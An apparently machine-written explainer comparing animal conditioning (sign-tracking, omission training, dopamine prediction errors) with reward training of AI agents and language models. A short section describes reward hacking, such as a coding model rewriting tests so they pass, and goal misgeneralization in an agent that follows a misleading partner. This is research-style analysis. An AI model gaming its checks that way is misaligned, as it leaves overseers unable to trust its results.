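# What sign-tracking and instinctive drift in trained animals suggest about reward-trained AI

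## Two kinds of conditioning, and how AI models are trained by reward

Sign-tracking and instinctive drift are two patterns of behaviour that psychologists and animal trainers found in animals working for food. In sign-tracking, an animal approaches and handles a cue, a signal that reward has regularly followed. Pigeons, for instance, peck at a lit key that comes on before food. In instinctive drift, a species-typical response gradually replaces a trained one while training continues. For example, a raccoon that had learned to drop coins into a box for food came to hold on to the coins. Both patterns can make the animal lose food, which is odd if animals simply learn which actions bring food.

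AI developers also train with reward. Their reward is a number, and the learner is a program that an algorithm adjusts to increase that number. AI safety researchers worry that such a program may come to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward, or may skilfully pursue the wrong goal once conditions change. How relevant the animal findings are to these worries depends on how similar the two kinds of learning are.

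### Classical and operant conditioning

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conditioning by what the experimenter arranges, not by what happens inside the animal. In classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, a cue comes before an outcome, and the outcome arrives regardless of what the animal does. For example, a dog that repeatedly hears a bell before getting meat starts to salivate at the bell, though it would get the meat even if it ignored the bell. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. A rat, for instance, gets a food pellet only if it presses a lever.

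Operant research goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in the 1890s shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or stepped on a platform. At first the cats clawed at everything. Over repeated trials their escape times fell, in one case from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike generalised this result in his "law of effect": an action followed by satisfaction becomes more likely the next time the animal is in the same situation.

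Procedures are easy to classify as one kind of conditioning or the other, but behaviour is much harder to classify. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, observe that virtually all conditioning situations involve both kinds of contingency. In the lever box, the pellet depends on the press, so the arrangement is operant. But the rat also sees the lever shortly before every pellet, which makes the lever a cue for food, like the bell. When the rat walks to the lever, it may do so because walking there has been rewarded, or because animals tend to approach things that predict food. Conversely, the meat that follows the bell doesn't depend on what the dog does, but it still arrives just after the dog has done something, and the law of effect could strengthen that behaviour by accident.

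Animal training also mixes the two kinds of conditioning. Someone who teaches an animal to carry an object for food also unintentionally teaches it that the object comes before food. To find out which process drives a response, an experimenter has to create a situation where the two would produce different behavior, for example by cancelling the food whenever the animal responds to the cue.

### A rule for learning predictions

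Temporal-difference learning is a method for learning to predict future reward. It assigns to each situation *s* a number V(s), an estimate of the reward still to come from there; the full set of these estimates is the value function. Whenever situation *s* gives way to a next situation *s′*, with reward *r* arriving on the way, the method corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

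The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what arrived (the reward plus the value of the new situation) and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error each correction removes. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than sooner ones.

Suppose a cue is followed immediately by food worth 1, and α = 0.2. The trial ends with the food, so V(s′) is 0 and γ has no effect. The cue's initial value is 0.

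| Trial | Value of the cue before the food | Prediction error at the food | Value of the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.590 |

Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after *n* trials the value is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.89 after ten trials and 0.99 after twenty. Learning is quick while the food is a surprise and nearly stops once the cue predicts it. If no food comes on the fourth trial, the error is 0 − 0.488, and the value falls from 0.488 to 0.390.

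The same arithmetic explains blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin found in rats. If a tone already predicts food almost perfectly and the experimenter adds a light to it, the animal learns little or nothing about the light, even though food follows it on every trial. This happens because the tone leaves almost no prediction error to learn from. Conditioning therefore takes more than a signal and food occurring close together in time.

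For a single cue and an immediate reward, the temporal-difference rule is the same as one that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, trace temporal-difference learning back to that model and point out that the older rule treats each trial as a single event, so it can't account for timing or chains of cues. In temporal-difference learning, a cue that has gained value can do some of what food does, raising the value of a cue that comes before it. If a tone is added before the cue in the table when the cue is worth 0.488, and γ is 0.9, the prediction error when the tone gives way to the cue is 0.9 × 0.488 − 0, or about 0.44, even though no food has arrived. The tone's value then rises to about 0.09. Pavlov's laboratory had seen something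 similar in dogs, which came to salivate at a black square that had only ever preceded a metronome, never food, after the metronome itself had preceded food.

Physiological evidence suggests that brains compute something like this. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reviews work that began in the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that many dopamine neurons in the macaque midbrain behaved much like the error term. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for reward, did not change their firing at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Other laboratories have replicated the core finding many times, in several species. The review also lists results that the standard model does not explain. Some dopamine neurons show quite different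 patterns, and dopamine release in one region, the nucleus accumbens, climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward that it fully predicts. Theorists can account for that climb by adjusting the model, but researchers still disagree about what it means. The rule is best treated as a good approximation to one signal in the brain.

Even where the approximation is good, the rule covers only prediction and doesn't specify what the animal does. A cue value of 1 fits a dog that salivates, a rat that waits at the food tray, a rat that gnaws the lever, or an animal that sits still. Rescorla and Wagner left this open too, assuming only that a stronger association would make some response stronger or more likely. Dayan and colleagues call it a convenient fiction that classical conditioning is about learning predictions while operant conditioning is about learning actions, since an experimenter can see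 an animal's predictions only through the responses they bring out. Sign-tracking and instinctive drift are puzzling because of the form the responses take, and something outside the rule has to explain that form.

### How an artificial agent turns reward into action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward. In each situation, the agent takes an action, then receives a reward and enters a new situation. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in a given situation. Rescorla and Wagner did not specify how predictions become behaviour, but an engineer must, because otherwise the agent would do nothing.

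One solution is to learn action values. The agent estimates the reward that follows each action in each situation and favours the actions with higher estimates. Dayan and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which one action always earns a reward of 1 and another always earns 0. The agent's estimates approach these values, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities of choosing each action. A parameter μ sets how sharply the agent prefers the better option; at μ = 3 it takes the rewarded action about 95 percent of the time. In their example the rewarded action is to withhold a peck and the other is to peck. The algorithm would learn the opposite preference just as readily if the rewards were swapped, because the two actions differ only in the rewards they have earned, whereas for a pigeon facing a signal for food, pecking and not pecking are very different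 actions.

Policy-gradient methods skip the estimates and adjust the policy itself. The policy depends on a set of numbers θ, which in a neural network are the strengths of its connections. The agent acts, adds up the reward G that follows, and updates:

θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, and the term after G is the direction of change in θ that makes this action more likely. A larger reward produces a larger change. Suppose an agent has two actions with equal scores, so that each has probability 0.5. It takes one of them and receives a reward of 1. With α = 0.2, the score of that action rises by 0.1, the score of the other falls by 0.1, and the probability of repeating the action rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from G, such as the average reward, so that an action with a worse result than usual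 becomes less likely.

The basic policy-gradient method contains no V(s) at all. A cue cannot gain value in such a learner in the sense of the table above, because the learner has no place to store it. (A large network might come to represent expected reward somewhere in its connections anyway, but nothing in the update requires it.)

Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function that the agent learns by the temporal-difference rule. After each action, the critic's prediction error replaces G in the actor's update. An action that leads to a valuable cue therefore produces a positive error and becomes more likely, even before any reward has arrived. Of the standard designs, this is the closest to an animal that works to obtain a cue. The resemblance is limited, because a plain actor-critic agent should learn not to peck at a cue when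 pecking cancels the food. If the cue's value is 0.488, pecking produces an error of −0.488, and the update makes pecking less likely. The critic evaluates actions by what follows them, so a cue's high value does not in itself favor any particular movement.

These designs resemble theories of animal learning partly because they drew on them. In *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, the journalist Crair (2025) describes how Richard Sutton studied psychology before moving to AI and searched the literature on animals for ideas that engineers lacked. Sutton and Andrew Barto, who began working together in the late 1970s and received the 2024 Turing Award, built agents that try different actions and remember which ones brought reward in which situation. "It's basically instrumental learning," Sutton told Crair. The other main source is optimal control, the mathematics of steering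 a system while minimizing a chosen quantity, which drew little on the study of animals.

This ancestry is a reason to expect similar learning curves in animals and machines, and perhaps similar mistakes about what predicts what. It is a weaker reason to expect sign-tracking in machines, because engineers borrowed accounts of prediction and of how consequences select actions, but not pecking or any other response that evolution attached to the expectation of food.

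### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers train it in stages, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes formally. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model on a very large body of text to maximise the sum of log P(xₜ | x₍₁ … ₜ₋₁₎), the log-probability it assigns to each actual token given the ones before it. The model receives no reward at this stage and produces nothing that has consequences. It only becomes better at predicting what people wrote. The pretrained model is fluent and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

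In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same kind of training on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly brings out and formats abilities the model already has.

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. The model writes its own answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise their expected reward. In the terms used for other agents, the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction becomes the reward. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid.

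The developers of Mellum 2 chose the automatic kind. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data had an answer that a program could check, so they did not need a learned reward model, whose noise might have swamped the signal. They ran reinforcement learning twice, starting from two separately fine-tuned versions of the model, and got one model that follows instructions and another that reasons at length before it answers. Both runs used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Because that average serves as the baseline, GRPO does not need the critic that proximal policy optimization, an older but still common method, usually trains.

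Any comparison with animals depends on the training algorithm. The temporal-difference account of how a cue acquires value fits an actor-critic agent in a maze quite well, but it fits a language model trained with GRPO poorly, because no part of GRPO estimates the value of an intermediate situation. Evidence of cue-seeking in one system would therefore not automatically apply to the other.

Pretraining also affects which behaviours reward can reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this last stage of training, compares reinforcement learning to a sculptor because it reshapes attempts that the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. This follows from the policy-gradient update, which applies only to actions the agent took. Similarly, Thorndike's cats learned to escape through the clawing and biting that a confined cat does anyway. If anything in a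 language model corresponds to a raccoon's instincts, pretraining is the best candidate, because it comes before the reward and supplies the behaviour that reward selects from. This parallel is a loose inference, since evolution gave the raccoon particular responses to food, while pretraining gives a model habits of writing but no response to reward as such.

The reward stage has also become more important. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that capability gains come increasingly from techniques developers apply after initial training, though larger pretraining runs still help.

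### Two known failures, and what the animal findings would predict

AI safety researchers distinguish two ways a reward-trained system can end up doing what its designers did not want. In specification gaming, or reward hacking, the reward is flawed, and the system earns a lot of it in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded when the tests pass might learn to rewrite the tests.

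In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner, which during training always led it to the spheres in the right order. When the researchers later substituted a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, moving skilfully around obstacles while being penalized repeatedly. The term also implies that the agent remains competent, so it does not cover an agent that merely gets stuck when conditions change.

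In both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, the system earns high reward throughout training. In the troublesome animal cases, by contrast, the animal loses reward during training. A pigeon may peck even when pecking cancels its food, though it can observe this consequence on every trial. An AI system that did the same would show a failure that neither term covers. Applying the animal findings to AI therefore gives two predictions that we would not expect from specification gaming and goal misgeneralization alone.

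Sign-tracking suggests the prediction that a reward-trained system will keep pursuing a cue even when doing so reduces its reward during training. A fair test would pair a cue with reward for a while, then withhold the reward whenever the system pursues the cue, and continue training. To confirm the prediction, pursuit would have to level off well above zero while the penalty remained, because any learner with a small learning rate takes time to drop a habit. An ordinary policy-gradient or actor-critic agent that keeps trying both pursuing the cue and leaving it alone should learn to leave it alone.

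If reward-trained models show instinctive drift, older behaviour should return while training continues. Dayan and colleagues stress that in several of the animal cases, the animal first performs the rewarded action well, and other responses then slowly overwhelm it. In a language model, the older behaviour would be whatever pretraining had made likely. The model's reward would rise as it learned the task and then fall as the older habits returned, even though the task and the rule for giving reward stayed the same. A relapse after the reward stops, or after developers begin training on something else, would not count as drift, since ordinary forgetting explains both.

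## How a signal for food comes to attract an animal

### Pigeons and the lit key

In the 1960s, psychologists who wanted a pigeon to peck a key, a small disc on the wall of its box, usually had to shape the response by hand. They gave the hungry bird grain for turning toward the key, then for moving closer, and finally for pecking. Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins left out the shaping in a 1968 experiment. A light behind the key came on for eight seconds, and then grain appeared in a feeder below it, whether or not the bird had pecked. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reports that each bird had two sessions of 80 trials and that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once. Most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. Brown and Jenkins called the procedure autoshaping.

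Accidental reward could explain some of this pecking. By the law of effect, a bird that happens to peck just before the grain arrives should peck more. But reward can only strengthen a response that has already occurred, so it can't explain the first peck. Brown and Jenkins therefore measured how soon the first peck came, and compared these birds with others that got the grain before the light, or got light and grain at unrelated times. The comparison birds did not reliably peck.

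The later pecks are harder to interpret. In the main procedure, a peck at the lit key turned off the light and brought the grain at once, so the training was partly operant from the first peck on. Brown and Jenkins also trained 12 birds whose pecks had neither effect, and 7 of them pecked very little or not at all.

A later experiment by Gamzu and Williams, which Wessells (1974) describes in *An Experimental Analysis of Some Behavior-Environment Interactions in Autoshaping with Pigeons*, gives better evidence against accidental reward. They delivered grain with a probability of 0.03 in every second of the session, whether the key was lit or dark. About one light in four coincided with food, but the birds did not learn to peck. Other birds, which got the same number of light–food pairings but no grain between lights, pecked at high rates. When Gamzu and Williams moved these birds to the first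 arrangement, their pecking soon fell to a low level. Accidental reward should have kept them pecking, because they were pecking often at the time of the switch and grain must often have followed a peck. The prediction-error rule explains this result well, because if the box alone already predicts as much food as the box with the light on, the light produces no error to learn from.

A bird that doesn't peck a signal may be avoiding it or may be indifferent to it, and counting pecks can't distinguish the two. Wasserman, Franklin and Hearst solved this in *Pavlovian Appetitive Contingencies and Approach Versus Withdrawal to Conditioned Stimuli in Pigeons* (1974) by using a box with a key on each side and a tilting floor that registered which half the bird was standing in. On each trial, one of the keys lit up for ten seconds. Nothing the birds did affected the light or the delivery of grain.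 The researchers measured the share of the lit time that a bird spent on the same side as the light, so a score of 0.5 indicates indifference.

| Relation between light and grain | Birds | Share of time on the lit side, last five days |
|---|---|---|
| Grain straight after the light | 3 | 0.94 |
| Grain only at other times | 3 | 0.29 |
| Light alone, never any grain | 2 | 0.49 |
| Grain just before the light | 2 | 0.47 |

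All three birds in the first group were pecking the light by the second session, although pecking gained them nothing. The birds for which the light signalled no food never pecked it in 840 trials each. In a second experiment, Wasserman and Franklin's group also recorded where each bird stood when the light came on. Birds walked away from a light that signalled no food. In a third experiment, four birds each received both kinds of signal. They approached both at first, but three later withdrew from the one that signalled no food. When the experimenters swapped the signals' meanings, the birds' movements reversed.

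Earlier learning could interfere with pecking. Three birds first learned that the light meant no food, and then the light was paired with food. Two of them took 15 and 17 sessions to peck on three-quarters of the trials, and the third hardly ever pecked.

These results show that approach depends on what the light predicts, but they don't explain why a prediction of food should make a bird walk to a light. Wasserman and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is that animals have an innate tendency to approach good things, which extends to signals for them. The researchers found this rather vague. The second is that the light becomes rewarding in itself, so each step toward it strengthens the approach, much as a critic's estimate can strengthen an action that leads to a valuable cue. They objected that this doesn't explain why the bird approaches the light the first time. It also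 doesn't fit well with their box, where going to the light took the bird away from the feeder and left it less time to eat.

The third explanation was that the bird treats the light as if it were food. Jenkins and Moore had found good evidence for this. As Wessells summarises it, pigeons peck a signal for grain with short, forceful, open-beaked pecks, and peck a signal for water more slowly, with swallowing movements. But chicks also peck at a light that signals warmth, and rats approach and handle a signal for electrical stimulation of the brain, though the animal would not approach or handle either reward itself. Wasserman and colleagues concluded that none of the three explanations was adequate, alone or in combination. Hearst and Jenkins gave the behaviour the neutral name "sign-tracking".

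### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the food

In the usual version for rats, a lever slides into the box for eight seconds and then retracts, and a food pellet drops into a cup nearby. The pellet comes whether or not the rat presses the lever. Some rats run to the lever and sniff, press and bite it, while others go to the cup and wait there. Karl Zener saw similar behavior in dogs in the 1930s. When a bell rang before food, some dogs moved toward the bell, some glanced at it and then stared at the food pan, and some looked back and forth between the two.

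To measure the difference, Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience to Reward Cues*, calculate three numbers from what a rat does while the lever is out:

- response bias = (lever presses − cup entries) / (lever presses + cup entries)
- probability difference = share of trials with a lever press − share of trials with a cup entry
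- latency score = (average delay before entering the cup − average delay before pressing the lever) / 8

A rat's score for the day is the average of the three, and its final index is the average of its scores on the fourth and fifth days of training. The index runs from −1, for a rat that only visits the cup, to +1, for a rat that only handles the lever. Rats at or above 0.5 count as sign-trackers, those at or below −0.5 as goal-trackers, and the rest as intermediate.

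Suppose a rat presses the lever 60 times and enters the cup 20 times. It presses on 90 percent of trials and enters the cup on 40 percent, and it takes an average of two seconds to reach the lever and five to reach the cup. Its three numbers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.375, which average about 0.46. This rat clearly prefers the lever but still counts as intermediate. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

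They applied the index to 1,878 rats and classified 35 percent as sign-trackers, 35 percent as intermediate and 30 percent as goal-trackers. On the first day most rats favoured the cup, probably because they had already learned to collect pellets there. The sign-trackers and goal-trackers diverged over the following days, each group learning its own response at about the same speed. Rats that received the lever and the food at unrelated times learned neither response. The shares vary between suppliers and even between batches from one supplier, and hardship early in life makes sign-tracking more common.

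About a third of rats learn that a cue predicts reward but go to the food instead of the cue. This variation matters for any comparison with machines because it shows that learning the prediction isn't enough to produce sign-tracking.

It is uncertain whether people divide in the same way. In *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) review experiments that track people's gaze while a picture on a screen signals money. Some participants look longer at the picture than at the place where the money will appear. But when one team repeated its gaze measure after four months, the results were consistent for sign-tracking but not for goal-tracking, and the reviewers think it is too early to say that people fall into stable types.

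### Where the dopamine response goes

Both kinds of rat learn that the signal predicts food, so brain activity that encoded only this prediction should look alike in both. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, tested whether dopamine activity does look alike. They used two lines of rats, selectively bred over twenty generations for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place. Rats from the active line consistently become sign-trackers and rats from the other line goal-trackers, so the researchers knew in advance which response each animal would learn.

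Researchers measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six days of training, in five rats from each bred line. In the sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew from day to day and the response to the food shrank, as a prediction error should. In the goal-trackers, the food still produced a dopamine response at the end of training, and the response to the lever did not reliably grow. Yet these rats went to the cup as soon as the lever appeared, so they expected the food. Eleven ordinary rats, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, showed the same two patterns, so the breeding is unlikely to have caused them.

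Flagel and colleagues then gave rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, during seven training sessions. Rats of both lines responded less, but this alone doesn't show that the drug impaired learning, because a drugged rat may know what is coming and be too sluggish to act on it. An eighth session, without the drug, tested what the rats had learned. The rats from the sign-tracking line still did not sign-track, so the drug had prevented them from learning to. The rats from the goal-tracking line went to the cup as readily as rats that had never received the drug, so they had learned normally during the drugged sessions even though they had responded less.

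The recordings come from a small number of animals and one brain region, and a prediction-error signal could exist elsewhere in a goal-tracker's brain. The two lines compared in the drug test also differ in other ways, including impulsiveness and sensitivity to dopamine. But other methods support the same distinction. Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which using light to silence dopamine neurons only while the cue was present disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes an experiment on rats that had already learned. Injecting flupenthixol directly into the accumbens core reduced their sign-tracking, more so at higher doses, and left goal-tracking essentially unchanged.

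Researchers have more recently studied which dopamine receptors are involved. *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* (2025) reports that rats with more sensitive D2 receptors, one of the main types, sign-tracked more, while D2 sensitivity alone had no relation to goal-tracking. This is consistent with the broader evidence on dopamine, but in earlier measurements the D2 gene was more active in goal-trackers, and researchers have not fully reconciled the two findings.

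### Incentive salience and prediction error

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of incentive salience holds that a cue can become attractive and "wanted" in itself, beyond its value as a predictor of reward. The quotation marks are customary because the term does not imply a conscious wish, or that the animal enjoys the reward more. An animal will approach such a cue and work to obtain it, and the cue can prompt the animal to seek the reward again. On this reading, dopamine makes the lever attractive, and a goal-tracker has learned what the lever predicts but finds it less attractive than a sign-tracker does.

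The second of these properties is easy to test. After the usual training, Flagel and colleagues stopped giving food and let rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly. Rats of both lines poked more than control rats, for which the lever and food had been unrelated, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers. In two sets of ordinary rats, Meyer and colleagues found correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 between the index and how much the rats worked for the lever in this way. Temporal-difference learning also allows a valuable cue to reinforce actions, so the rats' willingness to work for the lever doesn't favour either theory. The difference between the groups is evidence for incentive salience, because both groups had learned that the lever predicted food.

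Heck and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a lever signalled a squirt of very salty water into the rat's mouth, which the rats found unpleasant. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt, and they were immediately drawn to the lever. A learner that relies on stored values would have a low or negative value for the lever, and could raise it only by tasting the salt water again while short of salt. The attraction must therefore depend partly on the animal's bodily needs when it meets the cue.

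On the rival view, dopamine carries a prediction error, a signal that drives learning. The macaque recordings that support this view are only correlational. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested causation directly with Kamin's blocking procedure, in which an animal learns little about a cue added to one that already predicts the reward. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, imitating the error that the established cue had removed, the added cue later produced more reward-seeking. This lasting effect is hard to explain if dopamine only makes cues more attractive at the moment they appear. It also doesn't fit neatly with the claim that only sign-tracking needs dopamine, because the stimulation increased the search for reward rather than handling of the cue.

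The simple prediction-error theory also has a problem, because an error signal based only on reward can't explain dopamine's role in learning that one neutral cue predicts another. In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) applied the blocking logic to cues that predicted only another neutral cue, with no food involved. They found that brief dopamine signals drove that learning too.

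The two readings are compatible if dopamine prediction errors are what make a cue attractive. Heck and colleagues favour an account of this kind, in which sign-trackers depend mainly on values built up from past errors, and goal-trackers depend more on a learned model of which event follows which. This would explain why the dopamine response moves to the lever only in sign-trackers. It doesn't explain why a high value would make a rat bite the lever. It also can't explain the salt experiment without an additional mechanism, because stored values alone would have kept the rats away.

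### Cue type, timing and uncertain reward

Whether a rat sign-tracks can depend more on the kind of cue than on the kind of rat. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, trained some rats with a lever and others with a clicking sound, because a lever produces sign-tracking and a click produces goal-tracking. Meyer and colleagues likewise note that sounds produce only goal-tracking. A click may predict food as well as a lever does, but it gives the rat no object to approach and bite. "Sign-tracker" therefore describes how an animal responds to a certain kind of cue. By analogy, a fair test for sign-tracking in an artificial agent would need a cue that the agent can move toward or act on, not just observe.

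Timing affects how fast the attraction develops. In *Temporal factors influencing the acquisition and maintenance of an autoshaped keypeck*, Terrace, Gibbon and colleagues (1975) varied the average interval between lights. Pigeons needed fewer trials before their first peck when the interval was longer, and the number of trials to reach a set standard of pecking fell as a power function of the interval. Adding a second light that food never followed slowed learning, especially when the intervals were short. A learning rule that treats each trial as one event can't produce the effect of spacing unless it also counts the time between trials. A plausible reason for the effect is that food is rarer when trials are widely spaced, so the light signals a larger rise above the usual rate of food in the box.

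According to Heck and colleagues, animals usually sign-track more strongly and persistently when food is uncertain than when it is certain. This is puzzling because, if food follows the lever on a random half of trials, the lever's value under the temporal-difference rule should settle around half the value of the food. An animal that approached cues in proportion to their value would then approach less. When food is uncertain, sign-trackers also release more dopamine, and goal-tracking tends to decline, at least when the cue is a light or a tone that the animal has little chance to handle.

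Uncertainty about food doesn't always make animals approach its signal more. In the second experiment by Wasserman and colleagues, grain could come at any time during the light or in the half-minute after it, and on some trials didn't come at all. While the light was on, the pigeons spent 66 percent of the time near it, compared with 94 percent when grain always followed on schedule, and they pecked less regularly. The light was also a poor predictor of when the food would come, which may have made the pigeons less likely to approach it.

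Neither of the main theories easily explains why half as much food should produce more approach. Incentive salience in its original form makes a cue attractive in proportion to the reward it signals, so it predicts less approach. The prediction-error theory better explains the dopamine signal. If the cue has a value of 0.5, every trial ends in an error of +0.5 or −0.5, so the signal never dies away as it does when food is certain. But a persistent error does not by itself determine how vigorously an animal approaches the lever. A liking for gambles is also an unlikely explanation, because animals given a choice almost never prefer the uncertain reward. Heck and colleagues hypothesise that an unreliable cue acts as a challenge, which mobilises effort through stress hormones and encourages the animal to explore.

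The effect can also outlast the uncertainty. In one experiment, rats that began training with highly uncertain rewards kept responding more vigorously to cues later, regardless of more recent conditions.

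## Animals that approach the signal even when it costs them food

In ordinary autoshaping, grain usually arrives soon after a peck, so accidental reward might help keep the bird pecking. Omission training rules this out. The light still comes before food, but a peck at the light cancels the food on that trial, and food regularly follows whatever the bird does instead. If consequences alone controlled pecking, the bird should stop, apart from an occasional exploratory peck.

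Lewon and Domjan trace the method to the psychologist Fred Sheffield, who withheld a dog's food whenever it salivated at the signal. One dog, Vicki, went on salivating through 800 such trials. A dog may be unable to hold back its saliva, but psychologists had treated the pigeon's peck as a model case of behaviour controlled by its consequences.

Omission training penalises the peck, but it also weakens the light as a signal for food. A bird that pecks on 60 percent of trials gets food after only 40 percent of the lights. If it pecks less, the light predicts food better again. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a peck equalled the light's value under the temporal-difference rule, with food worth 1. That value would hover around 0.5, where it equals the share of lights followed by food, and the bird would lose half its food indefinitely. So a fall from constant pecking to pecking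 on half the trials does not prove that the bird has learned that pecking cancels the food.

### The experiments of 1969

David and Harriet Williams applied omission training to the pigeon's key peck in *Auto-maintenance in the pigeon* (1969). In their first experiment, a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed. If the bird pecked the key, the light went out at once and no grain came. Ten birds were under this rule from the first pairing of light and food. According to Lewon and Domjan, all ten began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds had first received food for pecking. When pecking began to cancel the food instead, they pecked slightly less often but continued over more than 1,000 trials. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi note in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (2014) that only one pigeon, P19, collected more than 90 percent of the available food.

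The second experiment, a control, confirmed that birds peck the light only if food follows it at least some of the time, so the brightness or novelty of a lit key was not enough to explain the pecking.

In the third experiment, Williams and Williams gave the pigeons a harmless alternative. Two keys lit up and went dark together. Pecking one cancelled the food, while pecking the other had no effect. The birds still pecked, but mostly at the harmless key, so they got more of the food. The experimenters then swapped the two keys' effects several times without warning, and the birds soon moved their pecks to the key that had become harmless.

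The fourth experiment added a key that stayed lit all the time, including between trials, and changed position after each trial. Pecks at this key were harmless too. When it was the only lit key, most birds pecked it. When the food-cancelling key was also lit, the birds pecked that one and largely ignored the permanent one. A harmless key that came on and went off with the food-cancelling key did draw pecks away from it. To save the birds' food, a harmless key therefore had to be a good signal for food as well as something to peck, and a constantly lit key is a poor guide to when food will come.

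The birds in the third experiment may have favored the harmless key because they learned that pecking the other key lost them food. Alternatively, the harmless key may simply have become the more attractive signal, because food always followed when a bird went to it, while going to the other key often led to no food. Lesaint and colleagues rely on the second explanation in their model of these experiments.

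### Whether the light going off is a reward

One rival account uses the law of effect to explain the pecking by a hidden reward. On trials without a peck, the light goes off just as the grain arrives, so the bird may come to value the light going off. A peck also turns the light off, which would give the bird a small reward at the moment it loses a large one. Repeated pecking would then break the link between the light going off and food, so pecking would decline until the link recovered, and then return. Williams and Williams had seen pecking rise and fall in much this way. Steven Hursh and colleagues defended an account of this kind in 1974.

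Schwartz (1972) had already tested this directly in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*. He left the light on while the birds ate and turned it off when the food ended, so if they learned anything about darkness, they should have learned to dislike it. For two of his four pigeons, a peck still turned the light off, while for the other two, a peck had no effect on the light, which stayed on for its full six seconds and then went out without food.

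All four birds pecked persistently, the first two on 50 and 47 percent of trials and the other two on 66 and 65 percent. Even the lowest of these rates was higher than those of ten of the thirteen birds in the 1969 procedure. The comparison also implies that most of the earlier birds lost between about a tenth and a half of their food. Four pigeons are a small sample, but the rival account predicted that pecking would fall well below the earlier level, and it rose instead. Schwartz thought the longer overlap between light and grain might have strengthened the pairing.

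In a later study, published by Myerson and colleagues in 1979, pecks delayed both the change in the light and the grain. All the pigeons kept pecking, according to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts. The penalty was milder, since the birds got their food late instead of losing it, but each peck also delayed the light change that was supposed to reward it. That hidden reward may add to pecking in some procedures, but pecking doesn't depend on it.

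### What the consequences do change

*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972) showed that pigeons are sensitive to losing food by pecking, even though they keep doing it. A peck at a red key cancelled the food on that trial, while pecking a white key had no effect on whether food came. The researchers matched how often food followed the white key to how often each bird obtained it on red-key trials. Both colours therefore predicted food equally often, which removes the problem of the weakened signal.

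All eight pigeons pecked the white key much more than the red one. On the occasional trials when both keys were lit, they preferred the white key. When the experimenters reversed the colours, the birds' behaviour shifted accordingly. Losing food for pecking therefore reduced pecking but did not eliminate it.

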